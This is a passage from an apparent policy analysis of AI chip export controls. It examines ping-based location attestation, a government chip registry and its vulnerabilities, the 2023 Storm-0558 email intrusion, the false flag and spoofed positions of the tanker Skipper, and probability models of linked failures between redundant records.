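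The precedent for the chipmaker's attestation service is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls while still letting the government decrypt them. In 1994, a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the mechanism for government access. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

CAIS Action Fund replies that a location ping needs only a software update and the attestation that Nvidia already sells. Unlike the Clipper chip, which exposed the content of conversations, a ping reveals nothing about what a chip is computing. The reply is a good answer to the fear of remote shutdown, because signing a random number requires no command that could stop the chip.

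The text CAIS Action Fund quotes only prevents the bill from being read as requiring kill switches, so the group goes too far when it adds that the bill explicitly forbids them. Revocation could also have some of the effect of a kill switch without stopping the chip, because customers who insist on attestation would no longer send the chip private data.

The fear of leaked locations is harder to dismiss. CAIS Action Fund points out that chipmakers already gather more intrusive data, such as power use, and Nvidia's attestation service does collect IP addresses and unique device identifiers. But a mandate would add many chips whose owners have so far chosen not to use the service, and a single database of chips, owners and locations would be more valuable to a spy than any of its parts. Using the existing service avoids new hardware but makes a break-in at Nvidia more serious.

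CAIS Action Fund also reassures critics that companies would keep the location data and tell the government only about credible signs of diversion or tampering. On the same page, it quotes David Sacks, whom it calls the White House AI czar, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because it is profitable. If Sacks is right, BIS shouldn't let the chipmaker decide what to report. Each month, BIS could pick a few hundred chips at random and ask for their signed replies and timings. This would test Nvidia's judgment without giving the government the location of every data center.

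## The government registry that sets the expected owner and location

Even if BIS collected signed replies itself, it would still need to know where each chip should be. A location check can show that a chip is in Jakarta. Whether that is a problem depends on which company and site BIS has approved for the chip, and BIS has no complete list. Several proposals would create one, but the location check would then depend on the same government record that holds the owner's name.

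### Who would report what, and when

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, drafted a rule that they think BIS could adopt without new powers or money. It covers changes of owner or address that involve a foreign place or company, if more than 100 items move within three months. The previous owner must report the transfer by the end of the following month by emailing BIS a spreadsheet, along with the purchase order if there is one. For each item, the spreadsheet lists the serial number, the product, whether the item is lost, the new owner, the company that owns or runs the new site, and the expected dates of the transfer.

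If a chip moves on March 1, the report is not due until April 30, so a location check can rely on an expected site that is two months out of date even if everyone follows the rule. Even a move between two buildings of the same company counts as a change of location, but a lease does not count as a change of ownership. An item can also be a server with eight chips, so 100 servers containing 800 chips could move in three months without a report.

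*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, 2024) proposes starting registration at the factory. Nvidia and AMD had more than 95 percent of the market for high-end AI chips, so the government could register new chips by working with two or three companies. Owners would then report transfers to BIS. Convergence Analysis, the research group that published the proposal, expected more trouble with sales between two foreign companies. The United States had never required reports on such sales and would have to threaten to cut off companies that refused, which would probably anger its allies.

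In comments to BIS, the think tank CNAS (2024), which later published Grunewald and Fist's draft rule, suggested combining a chip registry with random inspections. Avellar and Grunewald's proposed registry would also let BIS pick chips at random and ask for their return. They would like it to cover re-exports from other countries, but doubt that every foreign government would cooperate.

Huizenga's text of the Chip Security Act permits but does not require Commerce to keep a record. The record would probably begin at export, because the text does not direct Commerce to apply any of its rules to chips inside the United States. The clause permitting the record has no rules about who may change an entry or how long Commerce must keep the old version.

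### What BIS already has

Besides license applications and export filings, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) receives reports on particular products or buyers. One rule in its export regulations requires exporters to report after shipping certain high-performance computers to listed countries. According to IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, exporters and buyers involved in H200 sales to China must submit their plans for checking customers and guarding the chips, along with a list of remote customers in countries of concern.

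The November 2026 rule will add reports required under its exemption for American-owned buyers. Morrison Foerster explains that the exporter, or whoever later transfers the chips, must file them. The rule amends the part of the regulations where Grunewald and Fist wanted to put their notice.

None of this gives BIS a current inventory for most data centers, and it has few people who could inspect them. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia in 2025. Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit what BIS can investigate inside China, so BIS would find it especially hard to check the entries for chips it has licensed there.

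### From an entry to an alarm

Take an invented chip, number 5501. BIS has licensed it for company A at a data center in Kuala Lumpur. A routine check would work like this:

1. Company A files an entry that lists itself as the owner and Kuala Lumpur as the site.
2. The verifier looks up the entry, chooses a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur and sets a time limit of 4 milliseconds.
3. The chip signs the landmark's challenge, and the landmark times the reply.
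4. The verifier compares the time with the limit. A late or missing reply raises an alarm.
5. If there is an alarm, an official looks up the owner and calls company A.

Only the third step measures anything. The registry supplies the site, the limit and the telephone number.

Suppose the chip is really in Jakarta and is used by company B, which the license does not allow. Jakarta is about 1,180 kilometers from Kuala Lumpur, so a round trip between them would take nearly 8 milliseconds even at the speed of light, and the check would raise an alarm. But if the entry lists Jakarta as the approved site, the verifier will use a landmark in Jakarta. The reply arrives in 2 milliseconds and the chip passes. The reading is correct, and the device key, landmark and network have all worked as they should.

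An earlier text of the Chip Security Act, published by the House Select Committee on China, contained this dependence. It would have required license holders to report credible information that a chip was somewhere other than "the location specified in the application". If the application listed Jakarta, this requirement would not have applied to a chip in Jakarta.

The registry matters less when a ban covers a whole country. If BIS only wants to know that chip 5501 is outside China, a quick reply from the chip to a landmark in Jakarta is enough, whatever its registry entry lists. But H200s may still be exported to China under license, though Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling them there. As long as some chips may lawfully be in Shenzhen, the verifier needs the registry to tell a licensed chip there from a smuggled one.

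Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors also need a record of which chips should be in a building to confirm that the right ones are there. A very rough idea is sometimes enough, for example if a company claims to keep thousands of chips in a building that could hold only a few hundred. Avellar and Grunewald also propose that inspectors upload their photographs and reports to a database that BIS manages. If BIS kept the registry in the same system, one person with enough access could change both the expected site and the evidence from the visit.

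### Three ways for the entry to be wrong

If company A listed Jakarta from the start, the registry never listed the right site. Every later location reading matches that entry, and a complete edit history would only preserve the original lie. The best remaining evidence is the license, which BIS issued for Kuala Lumpur. But someone would have to compare the license with the entry, and officials may not do that if the software treats the latest filing as correct. The freight company's delivery papers and the Jakarta data center's contract with company B could also show that the entry is false, if BIS can get them.

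Under Grunewald and Fist's draft, only the previous owner reports a transfer. Requiring the buyer to report it too would catch some false entries, because a genuine buyer has little reason to support a stranger's lie. This would not help if one person controls both the seller and the buyer.

Suppose instead that company A filed the correct site, and a year later someone changed it to Jakarta. This leaves much better evidence, because there should be a year of signed replies to the landmark in Kuala Lumpur, which nobody can forge without the device key. The replies would then stop for a while and start again from Jakarta, with no transfer notice or new license to explain the move. But if BIS keeps these replies in the registry's own database, whoever changed the entry may be able to delete them.

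The safeguards BIS needs also depend on who made the change. An intruder may log in from an unusual place or at an unusual hour, but a login by a corrupt official who edits entries every day would look ordinary. To guard against the official, BIS would have to require a second official's approval or keep an append-only log, which would preserve the old entry. BIS could also notify both the owner and the original seller of every change. Company A might keep quiet, but an honest seller could object that it had shipped the chip to Kuala Lumpur.

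If someone deletes the entry for chip 5501, the verifier has no site to check and no owner to call. It may stop sending challenges to the chip, in which case the chip can't fail one. If the chip contacts a landmark anyway, the verifier will have a valid signature from a chip that isn't on its list. It should treat this as an alarm, not a software error.

A regular count would also reveal a deletion:

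entries now = entries last month + new registrations − retirements

If the registry had 100,000 entries, added 2,000 and retired 40, it should now have 101,960. A total of 101,959 means one is missing, and the chipmaker's list of serial numbers can show which. Counting entries can't reveal a false or altered site, because the total stays the same.

It also misses a chip that its owner falsely declares lost or scrapped, because the retirement is properly recorded. BIS could compare such declarations with ordinary failure rates. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45 percent a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. Other data centers may well have higher failure rates, through chance or harsher operating conditions, but a site of that size that reports 500 lost or broken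 chips in a year deserves a visit.

### The Microsoft key and the Commerce Department's mail

There is no public evidence that an intruder has changed an export record at BIS, but intruders have read email at its parent agency, the Commerce Department. In May and June 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558 got into mailboxes at 22 organizations, including the Commerce and State Departments. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was one of more than 500 people affected. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the official account, cites assessments that the group has ties to the Chinese government. It was published by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

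When a person logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. The mail system checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Storm-0558 had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016, so it could make its own tokens and did not need anyone's password. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's software, tokens signed with it also worked for government and business accounts. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed this, and it had no automatic warning for keys that were too old.

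The State Department noticed the intrusion first, on June 15. Its security staff had written their own alert for unusual activity in a log of mailbox access. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers with a more expensive license. State contacted Microsoft on June 16. Commerce learned from Microsoft on June 23 that it was also a victim.

The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and criticized the company for relying on a customer to discover the theft. Microsoft investigated 46 possible explanations for how the group got the key but still did not know when the board finished its review in March 2024. Microsoft had published a probable explanation in September 2023 and soon realized it was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March. Joyce (2024), a member of the board, wrote in *Cyber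 Safety Review Board* that he had since seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its basic security.

These intruders downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and the board describes the operation as espionage. Reading a mailbox is different from changing a licensing database, which may use other logins and keep its own backups. The case therefore shows that outsiders could read what companies send to a registry, but it is much weaker evidence that they could alter an entry.

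Someone who could only read the registry's records could still do harm. Grunewald and Fist propose that companies email their spreadsheets to a BIS mailbox. Anyone with access to that mailbox would get the serial numbers, owners and addresses for every large transfer that companies report. A secure upload page would be safer than email, but it would still need a reliable way to identify its users.

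The theft is more worrying for a registry that lets officials edit entries with the same kind of token. A forged token could give an outsider an official's permissions. The edit history would show the official's name, so investigators might suspect an honest employee or notice nothing odd.

The registry would also have to keep its logs long enough to trace a false edit. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that the intrusion may have begun before May 15, the published start date, because that date was based on logs that Microsoft normally kept for 30 days. Under Grunewald and Fist's draft, a transfer notice can arrive two months after the chip moved. If the registry kept logs for only 30 days, the record of a false edit could be gone before the next honest filing contradicted it. The board recommended that cloud companies provide a minimum standard of logging at no extra charge. BIS would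 also need someone outside the registry's staff to read the logs, since State's own alert exposed the theft.

### Registries in other countries

A second registry in the country where the chips are could provide some of the missing evidence. Malaysia, for example, announced in July 2025 that anyone who exports or transships American AI chips from its territory needs a permit. If its records showed that chip 5501 had left for Indonesia while BIS still listed it in Kuala Lumpur, the mismatch would indicate that one of the records was wrong. To avoid such a mismatch, an intruder who altered the BIS registry would have to change the Malaysian record too.

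The value of a second registry depends on where its information comes from. If company A sends the same spreadsheet to both governments, two matching entries are no better evidence than one. A customs officer's own count at the port would be better evidence because it doesn't rely on the company's report.

The host government also has interests. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned in its November rule that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. This gives a government reason to look for smuggling, but also to keep quiet about what it finds. It may also want to protect a large investor.

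Privacy law could limit what the two governments share. Huizenga's text requires Commerce to explain how its rules would work in countries that require companies to store data locally, and to be flexible where necessary. The foreign government could keep the full entries to itself and answer narrow questions, such as whether chip 5501 has an export permit. BIS would have to trust the answer, but could still compare it with the chip's replies.

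### One record or many

Avellar and Grunewald would reply to these worries that scattered records already hide a great deal. They argue that a registry would give BIS "a single source of truth" for finding patterns of diversion and inconsistencies between reports.

The argument for a registry is strong because it would reveal conflicts that separate company records don't. If companies in Johor and Bangkok both claim to have chip 5501, each company's file looks fine by itself, but a registry would show the conflict immediately. Officials could also use it to add up one buyer's purchases from several sellers and compare the total with the space the buyer has. The registry would have been less useful for tracing the servers in the Super Micro case. Prosecutors allege that the real machines were in China, where nobody had a reason to file a second entry.

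The benefit disappears if the registry keeps only one version of the facts. If the Bangkok company's report replaced the one from Johor, BIS would see no sign that anything was wrong. BIS would do better to store each report separately, with the name of the company that sent it, and to investigate when the reports conflict.

On present evidence, a registry would probably solve more problems than it creates. The smuggling cases that have reached court mostly involve false papers and front companies, not altered government records. BIS also has no current inventory to lose. But the danger would grow as officials came to rely on the registry. An error in a chip's registry entry would affect every ping and inspection of that chip, not just the people who use one exporter's file.

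Exporters must already keep their own records for five years, so BIS could check the registry against those records. Each month it could choose 200 entries at random and ask the original sellers for their copies. If someone had altered 1 percent of the entries, the sample would include at least one of them about 87 percent of the time. The sample would almost certainly miss a single altered entry among 100,000, but a smuggler needs far more than one chip. The comparison would catch only changes made after filing, because if an entry was false when the seller filed it, the seller's copy would be false too.

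## Oil tankers with false flags and false positions

No government has yet run mandatory location attestation for AI chips at scale, so nobody has measured how often it fails together with ownership records. Shipping is the closest precedent. For about two decades, large merchant ships have been listed in national registers and have broadcast their positions by radio, and some tanker operators have falsified both.

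### Who controls the flag and the signal

A ship's flag is its nationality. A country grants it by entering the ship in a register, which records the ship's name and owner. The ship carries a certificate as proof. The country controls the register, although some countries hire private companies to run theirs. The owner supplies most of the facts. Each ship also has a number under a scheme of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, and that number stays the same when the name, owner or flag changes.

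The position signal comes from the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a transponder that broadcasts the ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio. It was designed to help ships avoid collisions, and the crew controls the equipment. Anyone in range can receive the messages but can't verify them, because they carry no signature. The messages also include a radio number whose first three digits stand for the flag state, so whoever sets up the transponder declares the ship's nationality as well as its position.

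### The Skipper's flag

On December 10, 2025, the US Coast Guard seized the Skipper, a 333-meter oil tanker, on the high seas after it had left Venezuela. A judge had signed the warrant two weeks earlier, according to *U.S. Unseals Warrant for Tanker Seized by Coast Guard*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. The ship was flying the flag of Guyana.

Guyana's maritime authority said that evening that the Skipper was "falsely flying" its flag and was not on its register, as Newsday's *Guyana* (2025) reports. Guyana's register was correct but the ship's own record was false, so a port that checked the ship's papers without asking Guyana could have been fooled. Ship & Bunker's *IMO Calls for Coordinated Action Against Fraudulent Ship Registries* (2026) warns that companies selling fuel to ships can no longer rely on a registration certificate as a sanctions check.

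Checking a ship's flag with the register helps only if the person checking contacts the real register. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports an IMO warning that criminals impersonate maritime authorities with fake websites and forged documents. In Guyana, an organization that once had a contract with the country's maritime administration was registering ships without permission, according to Lloyd's List's *Guyana raises rogue registry warning as sanctioned tankers falsely fly its flag*. That past contract would make the organization's certificates hard to dismiss on sight.

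Guyana's registration rules could have raised doubts about the Skipper. According to Guyana Times' *Oil tanker seized by US not registered to Guyana*, the register accepts only ships owned by Guyanese nationals or residents, citizens of Caribbean Community states, or companies established under Guyanese law. None of the companies publicly named as the Skipper's owner clearly qualifies.

### Three companies named as owner

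In November 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Triton Navigation, the owner of the ship, which was then called Adisa and flew Panama's flag. The Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Oil Shipping Network Supporting IRGC-QF and Hizballah* describes Triton as a subsidiary of Centrum Maritime. Someone held Centrum's shares in trust for Viktor Artemov, whom the Treasury accuses of overseeing much of an oil-smuggling network.

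The tracking site MarineTraffic still listed Triton as the registered owner when the United States seized the ship, according to ABC News' *Satellite images suggest seized tanker 'deliberately' manipulated location data* (2025). The site listed Thomarose Global Ventures as the beneficial owner. Nigeria's maritime agency, NIMASA, called Thomarose the "purported" owner and said the company had not registered with the agency as a shipping company. NIMASA also described Triton as a former owner, so MarineTraffic's entry may have been out of date.

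In April 2026 a third company, Windward Shipmanagement (which shares part of its name with a maritime data firm), came forward and asked a US court to dismiss the government's attempt to keep the ship. The seizure had given the owner a reason to identify itself, because a company has to show that it owns a ship to get it back. Barr and Colarossi (2026), in *High Seas Vessel Forfeitures Face Constitutional Headwinds*, expect proving ownership to be difficult for ships that have operated without proper registrations or a paper trail. Even a buyer may not learn who owned a ship before. The head of a recycling firm that bought two other seized tankers said his company wasn't really sure who their previous owners were (MarineLink, *US Sells Seized Tankers for Scrap*, 2026).

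On December 4, 2026, the judge granted Windward Shipmanagement's motion. The Maritime Executive's *Court Dismisses US Forfeiture Claim for Oil Tanker Seized off Venezuela* (2026) explains that the law the government relied on covers property in a "foreign country", and the judge found that the high seas are not one. The government can appeal. The ruling did not decide the allegations about the ship's conduct, and the evidence about its flag and positions doesn't depend on the ruling.

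### Broadcast positions and satellite images

SkyTruth, a nonprofit that monitors the environment from space, compared the Skipper's broadcasts with satellite images in *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026). It found that the ship's managers had probably falsified its position from July 5 to 9 and from October 27 to December 8, 2025. ABC News verified more than a dozen images from the second period.

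| Date in 2025 | Broadcast position | What others observed |
|---|---|---|
| July 6 | Persian Gulf | Radar satellite: no ship at that position |
| July 8 | Persian Gulf, on a track toward Iraqi waters | TankerTrackers.com: at an oil terminal on Kharg Island, Iran |
| November 18 | Off Guyana | Satellite image: at the José oil terminal, Venezuela |
| October 30 to December 4 | Off Guyana | Satellite images: off Barcelona, Venezuela |

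In the autumn, the ship's broadcast position was about 550 miles (885 kilometers) from its real one. The images are better evidence of where the ship was than of when it took on oil. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Forfeiture of Oil Tanker and 1.8M Barrels of Crude* says the ship loaded about 1.8 million barrels in November, while gCaptain, citing the data firm Kpler, gives December 4 and 5. Both times fall within the period when the ship was broadcasting false positions.

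That autumn, the false flag also matched the false position. A Guyanese ship drifting off Guyana looks ordinary, so comparing the two would not have raised an alarm. The match may have been a coincidence, because a ship's flag doesn't limit where it can sail. But the same people controlled the papers on board and the transponder, so the match was no evidence that either the flag or the position was true.

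### Evidence from outside the ship

A European Space Agency satellite took the July 6 radar image. A 333-meter ship should have been easy to see at the broadcast position, but the image showed nothing there. This meant the signal was false, but it didn't reveal where the ship was. To find out, SkyTruth asked TankerTrackers.com, a company that photographs and tracks tankers. The ship's managers could change what the transponder sent but had no control over either organization's images.

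Inside GNSS's *Dark Fleet Tanker Spoofing Exposed Off Venezuela* reports Kpler's finding that the Skipper had repeatedly broadcast a position at Iraq's Basrah Oil Terminal, whose logs had no record of the ship. A Kpler analyst told Scientific American that officials can also get information from port agents, ship brokers and lists of vessels waiting to load. The value of such records depends on who writes them. A log from José would have been less convincing than one from Basrah, because Venezuela's state oil company supplied the cargo.

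The AIS track by itself was weaker evidence. SkyTruth noticed movements that were unrealistic for a ship, but not every odd track is deliberate. On July 5, the Skipper appeared to jump around an Iranian oil terminal for about half an hour. SkyTruth attributes this to interference with satellite navigation by someone other than the crew, and notes that many GPS users have the same trouble.

A sudden jump in position can also look like ordinary travel. On December 10, according to the data firm Windward, the Skipper's signal reappeared 360 nautical miles from its last false position. If that position was from December 8, as SkyTruth's dates suggest, the ship would have needed to average only 7.5 knots to cover the distance, a speed a tanker can easily reach. Without the images, an analyst might have concluded that the ship had sailed there with its transponder off.

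Better detection would not necessarily have stopped the Skipper sooner. The United States had sanctioned it in 2022, and TankerTrackers.com followed its voyages between Iran and China in 2025, but the ship kept sailing until December. Similarly, a location check on chips could alert BIS to a diversion without stopping it if BIS lacked the staff or the legal power to act.

### How many ships do this

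The IMO listed 587 ships of all types under false flags in November 2026, up from 529 in April. Nearly 40 countries have reported misuse of their flags. According to Ship & Bunker, the IMO updates its database when it receives information about a false flag. The list therefore leaves out ships nobody has reported, and some of the increase may come from better reporting.

Commercial estimates vary widely. Kpler considered 354 ships at risk of using false flags in October 2026, up from 157 in November 2025, according to FleetLeaks' *Maritime Risk Soars* (2026). But in December 2025, Windward counted nearly 400 falsely flagged tankers besides the Skipper and three others. The two firms must be using very different definitions, so their figures can't be combined into a trend.

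The number of falsely flagged tankers carrying Russian oil has fallen. FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026) reports a count by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a think tank, which found 101 such ships in October 2025 and 45 at the end of June 2026. CREA credits detentions. Authorities boarded and detained about 13 tankers in European or British coastal waters in the first half of 2026, a small number compared with the drop.

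Many ships have switched to a genuine flag instead. CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026) counts 107 vessels that joined Russia's register between January 2025 and June 2026, and 72 of them delivered Russian fossil fuels worth €7.5 billion. A regulator that measured success only by the number of false flags would overstate its progress, because a genuinely registered ship can still carry the oil that sanctions target.

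There seems to be no comparable public count of false positions, or of ships with both a false flag and a false position. Windward detected 278 Iran-linked ships with false identities between August 6 and November 5, 2026, about two thirds of them tankers, but a ship can have a false identity without reporting a false position. To count false positions, analysts would have to compare each ship's signal with images from the same time and then rule out outside interference.

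One record can be false without the other. The Skipper had both a false flag and false positions, but the tanker Centuries, which US forces detained ten days later, had a valid Panamanian flag and a long history of false positions. These cases aren't a reliable measure of how often false flags and false positions occur together, because authorities don't choose ships at random. International law lets a warship board a vessel on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it has no nationality, so falsely flagged ships are more likely to be boarded. The combination is therefore probably more common among seized tankers than in the whole fleet.

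### What carries over to chips

Location attestation is stronger than this comparison suggests, because a ping-based check relies on timing rather than on a reported position. The 885 kilometers between the Skipper's real and broadcast positions would add about 6 milliseconds to a chip's reply. A chip can also sign its replies, while AIS messages are unsigned, but a signature alone would not have solved the Skipper problem. It would prove which transponder sent the message but not that the position in it was true.

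In another respect, the comparison makes chips look easier to track than they are. Satellites could photograph the Skipper whether or not its managers cooperated, but a chip sits inside a server in a building. An image may show that a data center exists and has cooling equipment, but not whether a particular chip is inside. There are also far more chips than ships. Oil traders pay firms such as Kpler to follow tankers because cargoes affect prices, but there is no similar market for tracking individual chips.

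Chips have no visible equivalent of the IMO number, which is marked on the ship itself and let investigators connect the Skipper with the Adisa despite the change of name. IMO numbers still need checking, because SkyTruth's account gives the same one for the Centuries and another tanker, the Bella 1, which must be a mistake.

The law also gives governments more power over a falsely flagged ship than over a falsely registered chip. On December 1, 2026, a European Union naval force boarded the tanker Soufia 1 in the Arabian Sea to inspect its papers and confirmed that it was stateless. If a chip registry listed a false owner, BIS would not gain a similar right to enter a data center in Malaysia, though it could refuse to license more chips for the company.

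## How much a second record is worth when failures are linked

The Skipper is the last of six cases in which one party could make both records useless. The Super Micro, Megaspeed and Skipper cases concern real events, while the other three are possible but have no known examples.

| Case | Shared party | Ownership record | Location evidence | Chips one failure can affect | What exposed it, or could |
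|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro (alleged) | The people behind Company-1 | False | False, with replicas in place of servers | Those in thousands of servers | Investigators have messages and video; a request for a signed reply could have exposed the replicas |
| Operator's network | The operator | False about the site | False if someone has copied the keys, otherwise late or missing | Those at the operator's sites | Freight papers, or fast replies from other companies' chips nearby |
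| Megaspeed (unproven) | A possible hidden controller or dominant customer | Accurate on its face but uninformative | Accurate but uninformative | All of one company's chips | Corporate filings and a registered pledge raised the questions |
| Chipmaker's service | Nvidia | False if it relies on Nvidia's list of keys and serial numbers | False | Potentially every Nvidia chip | A public log of certificates, or a recheck of stored replies |
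| Government registry | BIS | False | Accurate, but compared with the wrong site | From one chip to every chip listed | The original sellers' own copies |
| The Skipper | The people running the ship | False flag | False position | None (one ship) | Guyana's register and satellite images |

The real cases each involve one company or one ship, while a single failure at the chipmaker or the registry could affect far more chips. Which kind of failure deserves more attention also depends on how often each happens, which nobody knows. If front companies divert 10,000 chips every year, over 50 years they do as much harm as one failure at the chipmaker that hides 500,000.

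*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of engineering lecture slides by Rausand and Lundteigen, splits a shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor. The root cause is the basic reason for the failure, and the coupling factor is whatever exposes several safeguards to it, such as shared software or maintenance staff. For chips, one root cause is the high price that smuggled servers fetch in China, which BIS can do little about. The shared parties in the table are coupling factors, and BIS has more influence over those because it can decide whose word it accepts for each record.

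### The chance that both records are wrong

For any two records,

P(both wrong) = P(ownership wrong) × P(location wrong) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two records tend to be wrong about the same chips. It is zero if the errors are independent, positive if they tend to coincide, and negative if one record tends to be right where the other is wrong.

The formula is ordinary probability theory, but its use for safeguards comes from research on redundant software. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) modeled separate teams writing programs to the same specification. They considered what share of a large population of programmers would get each possible input wrong. Some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the next program is more likely to fail too. So even teams that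 never communicate write programs that fail together more often than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the failures are independent only if every input that matters is equally hard.

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods. A problem that is hard with one method may be easy with another, so the covariance can be smaller and, in principle, negative.

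With chip records, operators take the place of inputs, because some operators are a problem for any record that relies on them. Take an invented population in which 95 percent of operators are honest, and each of their records is wrong 1 percent of the time. The other 5 percent collude with smugglers, and each of their records is wrong 80 percent of the time. Then:

- Each record is wrong 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 80% = 4.95% of the time.
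- Independence predicts that both are wrong 4.95% × 4.95% = 0.25% of the time.
- Both are really wrong 0.95 × (1%)² + 0.05 × (80%)² = 3.2% of the time.

The true figure is about 13 times the prediction. Among 10,000 such operators, about 321 would have both records wrong, and 320 of those would be colluders. If BIS found that one of an operator's records was wrong, there would be a 65 percent chance that the other was wrong too.

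The example treats the two errors as independent within each group, so a colluding operator doesn't coordinate its lies across the two records. The errors are linked only because the same operators are more likely to have errors in both records.

| Population | Each record wrong | Independence predicts | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 4.95% | 0.25% | 3.2% |
| Honest operators make half as many mistakes | 4.48% | 0.20% | 3.2% |
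| Colluders' two records are always wrong together | 4.95% | 0.25% | 4.0% |
| 5% of operators can falsify only the ownership record, another 5% only the location attestation | 4.95% | 0.25% | 0.09% |

Better clerical work hardly changes how often both records are wrong at once, because honest mistakes rarely coincide. In the last row, each record is wrong as often as in the first, but both are wrong at once only about one thirty-sixth as often. An agency that tested each record separately could not tell these two populations apart, because it would get the same score for both.

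Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the same formula to intrusion detectors, programs that watch a computer network for attacks. They admit that nobody can know the covariance in full detail, since that would require knowing how each detector performs against every possible attack. They suggest estimating how often each detector misses each type of attack. For any given type, the better detector's miss rate is an upper limit on how often both miss, whether or not their failures are independent.

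For the population in the last row, the limit is 1 percent, because in every group of operators at least one record is wrong only 1 percent of the time. For the original population, the limit is 4.95 percent, no better than for a single record. So if BIS doesn't know how the errors are linked, a second record guarantees an improvement only if it is stronger than the first against some type of diversion.

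### What a clean record says about one chip

An inspector who sees two clean records for a chip wants to know how likely it is that the chip was diverted anyway. Suppose 500 of 10,000 chips have been diverted, so any one chip has a 5 percent chance of having been diverted before anyone checks its records. Suppose also that each record misses a fifth of the diverted chips and never flags an honest holder's chip.

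The ownership record is clean for all 9,500 honest chips and for 100 diverted ones, so a chip with a clean ownership record has a 100 in 9,600 chance, or 1.04 percent, of having been diverted. If the location attestation fails independently of the ownership record, it misses a fifth of those 100. That leaves 20 diverted chips among the 9,520 with two clean records, and the chance falls to 0.21 percent. If the location attestation misses exactly the chips that the ownership record missed, all 100 remain and the chance stays at 1.04 percent. Adding ten more records with the same weakness would not change it.

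A second record that catches fewer diverted chips can therefore be worth more than one that catches more, if its misses are independent of the ownership record's. Suppose such a record replaced the linked location attestation and caught only half of all diverted chips. It would leave 50 of the 100 hidden chips undetected and lower the chance to 0.52 percent. The linked attestation catches 80 percent of diverted chips when used alone, but it adds nothing here. Littlewood and Strigini similarly note that the best pair of intrusion detectors may not consist of the two best detectors.

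The records are even less useful for detecting a front company, because both are clean whether or not the company is a front. If the chance that it is a front is 5 percent before the inspector looks at the records, it is still 5 percent afterwards.

### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Two organizations could produce the two records separately to try to avoid linked errors. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested a similar approach for software in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. In this method, several teams write the same program and a vote decides between their outputs. Its supporters assumed that two programs would rarely fail on the same input.

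Knight and Leveson gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine the same specification for a program that would read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and handled questions about the specification by email to avoid giving accidental hints. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the experimenters accepted it. They ran the 27 accepted programs, nine from Virginia and 18 from Irvine, on a million random tests and compared the answers with those of an older program that had already been through several million tests.

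Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99 percent of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. The reported statistics imply that independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Programs from different universities also failed together. One Virginia program failed 323 tests, and one Irvine program failed all of those tests too. If their failures had been independent, the two programs would probably not have failed together even once.

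The students had made the same mistakes without copying. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs.

The experiment used one problem, the programs were 327 to 1,004 lines long, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience. Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to other programs. Supporters of the method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately.

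*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three programs that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular group.

The experiment is evidence that having different organizations produce two chip records doesn't ensure that their errors are independent. A server builder's auditor and a BIS officer work for different organizations, but they will make the same mistake if both accept a serial-number label as proof that the server is real. The link could easily be stronger for chips than for the students' programs, because an operator that has moved its chips wants both records to be wrong, while the students had no reason to want their programs to fail together.

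### The beta-factor model

Engineers often have too little data to estimate a covariance, so they use something simpler. The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, describes dependence with one number, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If each of two records is wrong with probability *p*, a simple version of the model gives

P(both wrong) ≈ [(1 − β) × *p*]² + β × *p*

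The first term covers independent errors that happen to coincide, and the second covers shared errors. The records are independent when β is zero, and the second record adds nothing when β is one.

With the 4.95 percent error rate from the invented population, a β of 10 percent means that both records are wrong 0.69 percent of the time. More than two thirds of that comes from the shared term, so even a modest β can account for most of the cases where both records are wrong. Matching the 3.2 percent in the example would require a β of about 64 percent.

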